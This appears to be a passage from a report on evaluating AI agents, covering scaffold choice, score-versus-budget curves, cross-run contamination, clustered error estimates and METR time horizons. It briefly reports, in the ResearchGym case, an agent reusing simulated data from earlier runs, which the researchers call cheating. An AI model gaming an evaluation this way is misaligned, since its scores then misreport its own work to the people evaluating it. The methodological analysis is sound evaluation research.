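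The main difference is what the model keeps from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had examined this arrangement two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, without the plans behind its earlier moves.

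The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
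|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 35.9 points when both harnesses are run at maximum effort. Effort affects the score a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that extra thinking helps the model reconstruct what it loses on the Standard harness but keeps on the Provider Adapter.

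The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, and 99.9% is the best of six closely spaced results. The same policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of these runs exceeded that cap, so it is not a good guide to Astra's budget.

The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. With the memory features its developer built for it, Astra scores 99.9%. Keeping useful notes is a real ability, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. But the lower score is poor evidence that Astra can't learn the games, because it learned nearly all of them once it could remember its own reasoning.

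Comparing figures from different harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement presented the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, like the outlet itself, compared it with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, retained reasoning and compaction together raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens, which suggests how much the scaffold had contributed to Sol's low score.

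### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about what makes a comparison fair. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model in the same plain scaffold, Terminus 2, for fairness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Evaluators who adapt the scaffold to each model may end up tuning it until the score rises, which Epoch AI warns against. A tuned scaffold can also contain the solution. In a test by ARC Prize and Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted scaffold on a game the scaffold's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

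OpenAI, by contrast, recommends relying on evaluations that use its production settings. Its models learn during training to keep their reasoning, and its products let them do so, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning tests them in a condition that few users meet. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound. The Duke result also does little to weaken the argument, since retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to any particular game.

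A common scaffold treats models identically but may still favor some of them. Koc and colleagues would have found Fable comfortably ahead of Astra if they had used only Claude Code, and the reverse if they had used only Pi. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training can make their models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. The ShellBench results only partly support this. OpenAI's three models all did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code, but only two of the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in their own developer's scaffold.

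Choosing the best scaffold for each model introduces its own upward bias. If an evaluator tries five scaffolds and reports the highest score, some of that score is due to luck, and a developer with the budget to try fifty will benefit more from luck. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another removes most of this advantage. On ShellBench, Astra and Fable tie at 65.3% when each model uses its best scaffold, with GPT-6.1 Sol 0.6 points behind.

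For ranking models, it is better to run them all in the same scaffold, and preferably to repeat the comparison in several, so that readers can see whether the order holds. Everything else should match as well. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a careful comparison of three scaffolds, all with the same models from the same provider, the same instructions and two hours per task. By contrast, *TerminalWorld* compares its own scores with those that developers published for Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.5 drops from 82.7% on Terminal-Bench to 53.5% on TerminalWorld, and Claude Opus 4.7 only from 69.4% to 62.5%. But GPT-5.5 was run in Codex at extra-high effort for the first score and in Terminus 2 at medium effort for the second, while Opus was run in Terminus 2 both times, at maximum and then high effort. The difference between the two drops therefore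 shows little about which model performs better on the new tasks.

Estimating the most a system can do requires the best available scaffold, the developer's recommended settings and a generous budget. A shared scaffold is a poor choice for a safety test, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever works best. Even the best available scaffold gives only a lower bound, since a better one may appear later. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is the right measure for claims about what the whole system can do.

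To predict how an agent will do in a particular deployment, the evaluator should test the combination of model, scaffold, provider and limits that will be used there. Averages over scaffolds can mislead. Across all five scaffolds, Astra passes 62.5% of runs and Sol 61.4%. In OpenClaw, however, Sol passes 63.0% at an estimated $0.33 per run and Astra 62.4% at $1.94, so a company committed to OpenClaw would pay about six times as much for Astra with no visible benefit.

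### Reading a score against its budget

When an evaluation limits time or tokens, an agent can fail because it is slow. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time, and up to about 68% in some scaffolds. A longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds with GPT 5.4 and cut a 30-point gap to 5 points with GPT 5.4 mini. Most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed, which matters to a user in a hurry but doesn't support a claim about ability.

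Plotting the score against the budget makes this visible. The evaluator gives the agent a large budget and records how much each run had used when it finished. For *N* runs, let $c_i$ be the time or tokens that run *i* used before finishing with a pass, and count $c_i$ as infinite if it never passed. The score at budget *b* is

$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } c_i \le b}{N}$$

A second line should show *T(b)*, the share of runs still going at budget *b*. With more of the same resource, the score can't fall below *S(b)* or rise above *S(b) + T(b)*, as long as the agent doesn't change its behavior to suit the limit. If it does, perhaps because it was given the deadline, the evaluator has to run the tasks again at each budget.

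Two invented agents with the same score after an hour show why the second line is needed.

| Time limit | Agent A passed | Agent A still running | Agent B passed | Agent B still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 72% | 34% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 31% | 56% | 41% | 12% |
| 60 minutes | 42% | 38% | 42% | 2% |

Agent B has reached a plateau, since nearly all its runs have ended and unlimited time could raise its score to 44% at most. Agent A was still gaining 11 points with each doubling when it was cut off, and its eventual score could be anywhere from 42% to 80%. The top of that range is probably too optimistic, because most of the runs that crashed in Anthropic's experiment would have failed anyway. Letting the unfinished runs continue would show where in the range Agent A ends up.

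The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. Kirgis and colleagues cite work on cybersecurity agents whose performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, over several orders of magnitude. On a linear axis, their curve appears to level off, and a reader could mistake steady gains for a plateau.

The axis should also show how much the agent actually used, because a setting such as "high effort" does not fix that amount. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins each model's effort levels with a line and notes that these lines typically flatten out. But on the Standard harness, Astra scored higher at maximum effort than with no reasoning effort, and cost about half as much.

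Raising a model's reasoning effort can lower its score. As effort rose, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 61.3% to 46.0% in the Pi scaffold but increased slightly in Codex. A drop in only some scaffolds is a reason to look for a fault before concluding that more thinking makes the model perform worse.

A flat curve can also hide a different limit. For example, more hours would not help a run that ends because of its output length. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, a limit its maintainers chose after running the tasks with ample resources. Leading models rarely or never reach that limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It also exceeded its maximum output length, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the full benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

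A plateau in an agent's score shows only that more of one resource doesn't help in this setup, not that the agent has reached the limit of its ability. For example, the score of an airline agent without a flight-search tool will stay flat, and very few of its runs may reach the time limit.

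## Runs that can change one another's results

Limits on time and actions also determine when a run stops. The evaluator normally scores the environment at that moment and counts the run as one piece of evidence. But work the agent started may still be in progress, and files or changes the agent left behind may remain when the next run begins.

In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) distinguish two conditions that evaluators often treat as a single cleanup task. Outcome finality holds when nothing after scoring can change the scored result. Cross-unit separation holds when one run cannot change another's starting conditions or result.

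### One delayed change, two problems

Suppose the airline's booking system were slow, unlike τ-bench's own tools, which finish their work before they return a reply. The agent requests a flight change and receives a reply that the request was accepted, but the change reaches the database a minute later. By then the customer has ended the conversation, and a second run of the same task has begun. Whether either condition holds depends on what the evaluator does.

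| What the evaluator does | Is the result final? | Are the runs separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at once, with one database for all runs | No | No |
| Waits for the change, then scores, with one database for all runs | Yes | No |
| Scores at once, with a separate database for each run | No | Yes |
| Waits for the change, scores, then restores the database and checks it before the next run | Yes | Yes |

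If she waits but uses one database for both runs, she learns that the first agent succeeded, but the second agent finds a booking that has already been moved. If she gives each run its own database but scores immediately, the second agent starts clean, but the first gets a zero for a change that went through a minute later. If she restores a shared database too early, she may get neither a correct score for the first run nor a clean start for the second, because the delayed change arrives after the restoration and alters the database during the second run.

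Whether a result is final also depends on the claim being tested. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that "visible at the endpoint", "committed within 24 hours" and "eventually committed" are three different outcomes. An immediate check is enough to test whether the booking had changed by the time the customer left, and the zero is then correct. But it is too early to test whether the agent got the flight moved. Likewise, if the evaluator simply stops watching after 30 actions, reaching that limit is no evidence that work already under way has finished.

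Separation means that no run's effects reach another run. Two separate runs can still fail for the same reason, such as the model misreading the same rule. When one run does affect another, measures that assume independent runs, such as pass^k, can still be calculated, but they no longer measure what they are defined to measure.

### A replay with the agent held fixed

Casheekar and Tangirala replaced the model with a program that made the same tool calls every time, to show that the evaluator's choices alone can change a score. They took the format of the tasks and tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to malicious instructions. The calls asked a small service on the same computer to store a value. The service acknowledged each request and stored the value 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. They ran 50 trials of each scoring policy at each delay.

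The first policy scores immediately after the acknowledgement, and the second scores after the operation has finished. The third cancels any pending operation, confirms that it can no longer take effect, and then scores.

| Scoring policy | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score immediately | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |
| Wait, then score | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 | 200 of 200 |
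| Cancel, confirm, then score | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |

Immediate scoring and cancellation give the same total for different reasons. Immediate scoring recorded 150 operations as failures that succeeded a moment later. With cancellation, the 150 failures were real, but the evaluator caused them, so cancelling makes a result final partly by changing it. As a control, Casheekar and Tangirala also ran 600 trials in which the service stored the value before replying, and the immediate and final results always agreed.

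The second half of the experiment used 200 pairs of runs. In each pair, run A requested a change, and run B then began with fresh task files but the same service. B set its own starting value and passed if that value was still there at scoring. In 150 pairs, A's change was delayed and overwrote B's value. In the other 50, A's change took effect before B set its value, so B passed. B's actions were the same in every pair, but its pass rate was 25% instead of 100%.

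The two runs had no contact in any of 200 pairs when they stored their values under different names. The same was true when the evaluator waited for A's operation to finish, restored B's starting value and checked it before B began. Running B before A also eliminated contact, which confirms that A's change was the cause.

Both figures of 150 come from the design, because Casheekar and Tangirala imposed the delays and three of the four were longer than zero. A different mix of delays would have produced a different percentage, and the repetitions show only that the setup behaves consistently. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is in published benchmarks.

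The mechanism could still affect comparisons between agents. If one agent tends to use quick operations and another tends to use slow ones that usually succeed, scoring them immediately will favor the first, and scoring them later may reverse the ranking.

### Contact in real evaluations

A grader, like a slow service, can change the state after a run. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it. The grader returns the right verdict but doesn't restore the agent's version of the database. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. However, the researchers' test harness scored each run separately after the session ended, so it read the reference solution's database instead of the agent's.

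In a run that demonstrated the fault, the agent changed nothing and said goodbye. The old code recorded a database pass, and the repaired code did not. The old code was wrong because it read the database after the evaluator's own software had overwritten it. Waiting longer would not have helped, since no operation was pending.

Files left over from one run can also affect a later one. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, an agent running in Claude Code found five folders from earlier runs and decided to reuse simulated data from one of them. The researchers call this cheating. The agent knew where the data came from, but the researchers had left it accessible. Whoever is to blame, a score that relies on such data reflects computation done in another run.

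Cybersecurity tests have had similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes runs that affected later ones, even though the institute was assessing them separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in separate environments also affected one another in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. These cases show that experienced evaluators can fail to keep runs separate, but a few disclosed incidents can't show how often this happens.

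Runs can affect each other even if they leave nothing behind. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that runs may compete for disk space, memory or a shared allowance of requests. If they exhaust that allowance, several can fail together. A developer who has just changed the agent may then conclude that the new version is worse, although the old one would have failed in the same way.

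### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also checked whether a reader could judge finality and separation from the papers and official documentation of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench and τ-bench. They counted a rule as explicit only if a public source stated both the rule and the resources it covers.

| What the documents describe | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
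|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting state, or keeping it on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling work that is unfinished when the agent stops | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Benchmark developers evidently think much more about resets than about unfinished work. RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research engineering, lets them start long computations and background processes, but its public documents don't explain what happens to processes still running when time runs out. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, thoroughly resets its virtual machine by restoring a saved state before each task, but its documents don't cover services outside the machine.

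Only SWE-bench, τ-bench and the security benchmark AgentCanary have explicit evidence that their runs are separate. Work that the agent starts cannot be left unfinished in τ-bench or ToolSandbox, which both test tool use, because their tools change the state through ordinary functions that finish before the agent continues. A grader that overwrites the agent's database can still cause problems in such a benchmark.

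One reviewer did all the coding, using public documents available on 15 August 2026. A benchmark whose documents leave out a rule may still have the right safeguard in its private code. Casheekar and Tangirala chose half of the ten benchmarks because their descriptions mentioned features such as persistent services or long computations, where unfinished work is a natural concern. Six in ten is therefore not an estimate for benchmarks in general. They did not count how many of the ten produce final results because the documents did not consistently state how long an outcome has to hold.

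### Order dependence in ordinary software tests

Software developers faced the same problem well before AI agents. They check a program with a suite of small tests and usually assume that the order of the tests doesn't matter. In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined how often and how badly that assumption fails. In a simple example from the paper's slides, one test creates a file and another reads it, so the second test passes only if it runs after the first.

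Zhang and colleagues collected 96 order-dependent tests from the bug reports of well-known projects. Of these, 94 caused false alarms, in which a test failed although the program was fine. A user of the Eclipse project reported 49 such failures, and the developers took more than a month to work out that the test order was the cause. The other two tests hid a real fault in a library from the Apache project for three years, because earlier tests set a value that the program should have set itself.

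Running the suite in its usual order would not have exposed any of the 96. Similarly, an agent benchmark that always runs its tasks in one order may give stable scores even though some runs depend on others.

Zhang and colleagues then searched the test suites of four programs and found order-dependent tests in all of them. Only 29 of the 4,176 human-written tests (0.7%) depended on order, but one program had 18 of them among its 75 tests. Running each suite just once in reverse found 21 of the 29. Shuffling the order 1,000 times found all 29, including four that the other methods missed. There may have been more, because deciding whether a test depends on order is NP-complete, and no known method does it efficiently in every case.

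These methods need adjustment for agents. Zhang and colleagues excluded tests with random results, so a single changed result after reordering proved dependence. An agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, so the evaluator has to compare pass rates over many runs. A check that takes less computation is to replay fixed actions, such as those of each task's reference solution, in several orders. If the environment and grader are otherwise deterministic, any change in the result suggests that one run affected another.

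Agents may also produce a larger share of false passes than the tests in the software study, where most errors were false failures. An ordinary test doesn't search for what earlier tests left behind, but an agent may look around its workspace and use whatever helps.

Running tests in parallel can expose dependence between them, just as changing their order can. Lam, Zhang and Ernst (2015) note in *When tests collide* that people who run tests in parallel also assume the tests are independent, and that this assumption often fails. Evaluators who run many agents side by side to save time make the same assumption.

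### Keeping runs apart

A fresh environment for every run is the best default. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents interfere with a program that is already running, starts each run in a new Docker container, a sealed software environment. The evaluators keep a run only if the environment starts properly, the other program is healthy at the start, the log is complete, both rule-based graders finish and the isolation checks pass. They exclude the rest instead of counting them as safe.

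Excluding runs can also bias the results. If an agent's actions cause an isolation check to fail, discarding the run may remove some of the agent's worst behavior. Evaluators should therefore publish how many runs they excluded for each agent and why.

A fresh container also protects only what is inside it. Runs with completely separate files can still affect one another through shared online accounts, passwords, outside services and request limits. Startup time may be less of an obstacle for agent runs than it was for software tests, where Zhang and colleagues found that using a new process for every test could make a suite take up to 138 times as long. Those tests lasted a fraction of a second, so starting the process took most of the time. An agent run often lasts minutes or hours, so starting a container takes up a much smaller share of it.

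Some environments are too large to rebuild before each run, so the evaluator has to restore them instead. The restoration has to cover everything the next run might touch and wait until no pending operation can undo it. The evaluator must then check the result, because a reset command can run without an error and still miss something. Leaving the reset to the agent is also risky. In *ResearchGym*, an agent that found its workspace confusing decided to start afresh and accidentally killed its own processes while cleaning up.

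Evaluators can either wait for unfinished work to complete or cancel it. Waiting shows what the agent's actions led to, but it can take a long time and allows any harmful pending action to go ahead. Cancelling is usually quicker, but it turns a possible success into a failure. It also works only if the service confirms that the operation can no longer take effect, because a cancellation request, like a booking request, may not go through.

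If the evaluator can do neither, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend reporting the result as unresolved, or working out how much it could matter. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs have passed, 30 have failed and 10 are unresolved. The final pass rate must be between 60% and 70%, so the evaluator can conclude that the agent passes more than half of its runs, but not that it beats a rival with 65%.

Shuffling the order of runs helps to detect contact between them but doesn't prevent it. It can make a comparison between agents fairer, though the individual results may still be wrong. If one agent always runs after another, it always starts with whatever the other left behind. A random order spreads that advantage or disadvantage between them.

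Grouping connected runs has a similar limit. In the replay experiment, counting each pair as one unit reduced 400 results to 200 but removed none of the 150 cases of contact. The evaluator no longer overstates how much separate evidence she has, but B still fails because of something A did. Grouping makes more sense when the connection is deliberate, as with an assistant that keeps its memory between sessions. An evaluator can also keep the individual results and statistically model how the runs are related, if she understands the connection well enough.

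All of these remedies require the evaluator to know what is still open when the agent stops. An ordinary log shows that the agent requested a change, but often not whether the change happened. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, a list of the operations and resources that may still matter after the run. Each entry identifies:

- the action that started the operation, and the system that controls it
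- a job number or other handle with which the evaluator can look it up
- its status, such as pending, succeeded, failed, cancelled or unknown
- the states it could still reach, and any way another run could encounter it
- the latest check, and how the analysis treats whatever remains open

For the slow airline booking, the entry would contain the request number, the status "pending" and the reservation that the second run is about to use. The evaluator looks up the request later and records that the change succeeded, which makes the first result final. She can also see from the entry that she needs to restore the reservation before the second run, or give that run its own database.

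The record is still only a proposal, and it depends on the software that fills it in. If a tool starts a background process that no monitor detects, the record will have no entry for it. Agents can report effects that the software missed, but an empty record still doesn't prove that nothing is open. System checks should therefore supplement the record where possible.

The evidence needed to show that runs did not affect one another depends on what the agent can reach. For a coding task without internet access, the evaluator may need to show only that each run had its own container and code, that all relevant processes had finished before scoring, and that no later run reused anything that could affect its result. With open internet access, nobody can list every possible effect, so the evaluator has to state which systems and what period the claim covers, and account for the connections within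 those bounds.

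## How much separate evidence a set of tasks provides

Tasks can provide overlapping evidence even when every run is kept separate. An agent that misreads an airline's rule about basic economy tickets will fail most of the tasks that depend on it, and each further failure adds little evidence to the first. Tasks also overlap when they share a code repository, a template, a database or an author. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from a dozen Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. An agent that knows Django's code well has an advantage on all of those tasks.

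### Fifty groups of ten tasks

Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-group correlation, ρ, the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same group. If ρ is 0, passing one task doesn't help predict the results of the others in its group, while if ρ is 1, the agent passes or fails each group as a whole.

The cost of the overlap follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of a single task's result, meaning its average squared distance from the mean. The total for a group of *m* tasks varies because each task varies (*m* terms of σ²) and because each task moves with the others (*m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρσ²). Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the group's average:

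$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would provide the same precision.

The table shows an invented benchmark with ρ = 0.3, on which an agent scores 70%. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the evaluator is trying to estimate.

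| Tasks | Groups | Tasks per group | Design effect | Effective tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.8 points |

An evaluator who ignores the 50 groups will report a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74%, when it should be about 62% to 78%. Doubling the number of tasks in each group hardly helps, because the effective number of tasks can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many she adds to the same 50 groups. Adding 50 new groups would help much more.

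When groups are large, even weak correlations within them substantially reduce how much separate evidence the tasks provide. If group sizes differ, *m* in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of tasks. If one repository supplies 230 of 500 tasks, *m* is at least 106, and a correlation of 0.02 produces a design effect of at least 3.1.

### Estimating the overlap from results

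An evaluator doesn't have to guess ρ, because the results contain the information she needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. With $s_{i,c}$ as the score on task *i* in group *c*, $\bar{s}$ as the average score, *n* as the number of tasks and SE as the ordinary standard error, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

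For every pair of tasks within a group, the triple sum multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. If tasks within a group tend to succeed or fail together, these products add up and the standard error grows. Otherwise, they roughly cancel.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three question-and-answer tests.

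| Test | What grouped questions share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of each ratio is the design effect, which is about 3.5 for MGSM. MGSM has 250 problems in ten languages each, and with ten versions of each problem, that design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the invented benchmark above. Its 2,500 questions provide about as much evidence as 700 unrelated ones. Sharing a passage doesn't always matter much, as RACE-H shows, so it is better to measure the overlap than to assume it.

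The formula needs a fair number of groups. If all the tasks belong to one group, their differences from the average sum to zero, and the clustered standard error is practically zero. Grouping SWE-bench Verified by repository comes close enough to this case to be a concern, because there are only a dozen groups and one is much larger than the others.

Tasks in agent benchmarks are often grouped at several levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces DigiWorld, a test of agents that operate phone apps. It has 15 apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending someone a payment. Each scenario comes in many configurations, with different data, colours and starting screens, and the agent attempts each configuration several times.

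To estimate uncertainty with this structure, D'Oro and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset from the observed results, with replacement, and records how much the score changes. They simulated benchmarks with known true scores, using parameters based on real DigiWorld results, and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true score. When the bootstrap redrew only the runs, the interval did so 17% of the time. This rose to 56% when it also redrew configurations, and to 95% when it redrew runs, configurations and scenarios.

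*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups and keeps every member of each, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the members within each group and gives more conservative intervals.

### METR's task families

METR, a research nonprofit, faces the same problem when it estimates time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested models on 170 tasks, with about eight runs per task, and fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to the logarithm of human time.

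They sorted related tasks into families and weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four families of one task each. This is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give the family of 16 a weight of 16, and counting every family equally, which would give it a weight of one.

The weights keep a large family from dominating the estimate, but they don't show how uncertain it is. To measure that uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues used a three-level bootstrap. In each of 10,000 rounds, they sampled families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and repeated the calculation. They found that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

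Individual horizons were much less certain than this trend. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones makes every model's horizon too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the rate of growth than in any single horizon. This reasoning works best when tasks of all lengths happen to be unusually easy or hard for AI. If only the long tasks happen to be easy, the newest models' horizons rise while GPT-2's two-second horizon stays the same, and growth looks faster than it was.

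Long tasks also provide the least evidence. The original suite included seven tasks from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours, and its longest task took 30 hours, while 66 of the 170 tasks took half a minute or less. The horizon of a model that passes most short tasks depends mainly on the few long ones, and running those few more often doesn't make them more representative.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's later suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement of how long humans take, so it used an expert's estimate. An error in one of those estimates affects every model tested on the task, so testing more models won't average it out.

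### A fixed list or a wider population

The correction for groups is necessary only if the claim goes beyond the tasks on the list. Miller's formulas treat the tasks as a sample from a much larger, unseen population, which is right for a claim about fixing bugs in software projects generally. But if an evaluator wants only the average on these 500 tasks and has run them all, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The share from Django is then irrelevant, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

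Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, address a claim of this narrower kind by estimating an agent's score on a full benchmark from a fifth of its tasks. They selected 100 varied tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using categories such as repository and description length. For GPT 5.2 Codex, the estimate was within 0.8 points of the score on all 500 tasks, at a cost of $47 instead of $225. Luck may have helped, since a random choice of 100 tasks would typically miss a score of 70% by about 4 points. The small error also doesn't show how the agent would do on a project outside the benchmark.

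A claim can also cover new cases of one kind but not another. D'Oro and colleagues chose DigiWorld's 15 apps deliberately, so they treated the apps as fixed and the scenarios within each app as a sample. Their intervals therefore cover new scenarios in the same apps. A company that wants to know how an agent will do in a different app needs a wider interval.

The same reasoning applies to scaffolds and whole benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and calculated how reliably each ranks the models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences the evaluator wants to measure. For one benchmark with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, it is

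$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from particular tasks suiting particular models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from particular scaffolds suiting particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. Most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that even adding unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

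Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of particular model-scaffold pairs, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections come from a fitted statistical model and assume that each added benchmark is about as informative as the existing ones.

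Even a carefully calculated standard error covers only random sampling variation, not bias in how the benchmark's tasks were chosen.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Running each task several times creates another kind of group, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. Let $p_i$ be the agent's true pass rate on task *i*. If an evaluator runs each of *n* unrelated tasks *K* times, the variance of the average score is

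$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

The first term reflects differences between tasks and the second differences between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second. In an example of Miller's, pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6 with one run per task. A second run of every task cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Running 500 tasks four times each would give 2,000 results, but the average would be only as precise as one from 1,000 separate tasks run once each.

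Real agents can be more consistent than this. In DigiWorld, agents never passed about 68% of the configurations and always passed about 32%. If an agent gets nearly the same result every time it attempts a task, repeating the task adds almost no information, and the evaluator should spend the money on new tasks. But if her claim is only about the fixed list of tasks, the first term disappears, and more runs are the only way to gain precision.

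A few identical results don't prove that the pass rate on a task is 0% or 100%. When all three of an agent's runs pass, the usual confidence interval shrinks to a single point, which greatly understates the uncertainty. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which in this case extends from 44% to 100%.

### What pass^k measures

If runs are independent and the agent passes task *i* with probability $p_i$, it passes *k* times in a row with probability $p_i^k$. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these probabilities over all *N* tasks:

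$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

The evaluator doesn't know $p_i$, only that *c* of *n* runs passed. Raising *c*/*n* to the power *k* overestimates $p_i^k$ on average. Yao and colleagues instead use the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only passes, which is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Any particular set of *k* independent runs contains only passes with probability $p_i^k$, so this share also equals $p_i^k$ on average.

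The order of the steps matters, because the average of the powers isn't the power of the average. Take two tasks with pass rates of 1 and 0.5. The average pass rate is 0.75, and pass^4 is

$$\frac{1^4 + 0.5^4}{2} = 0.53$$

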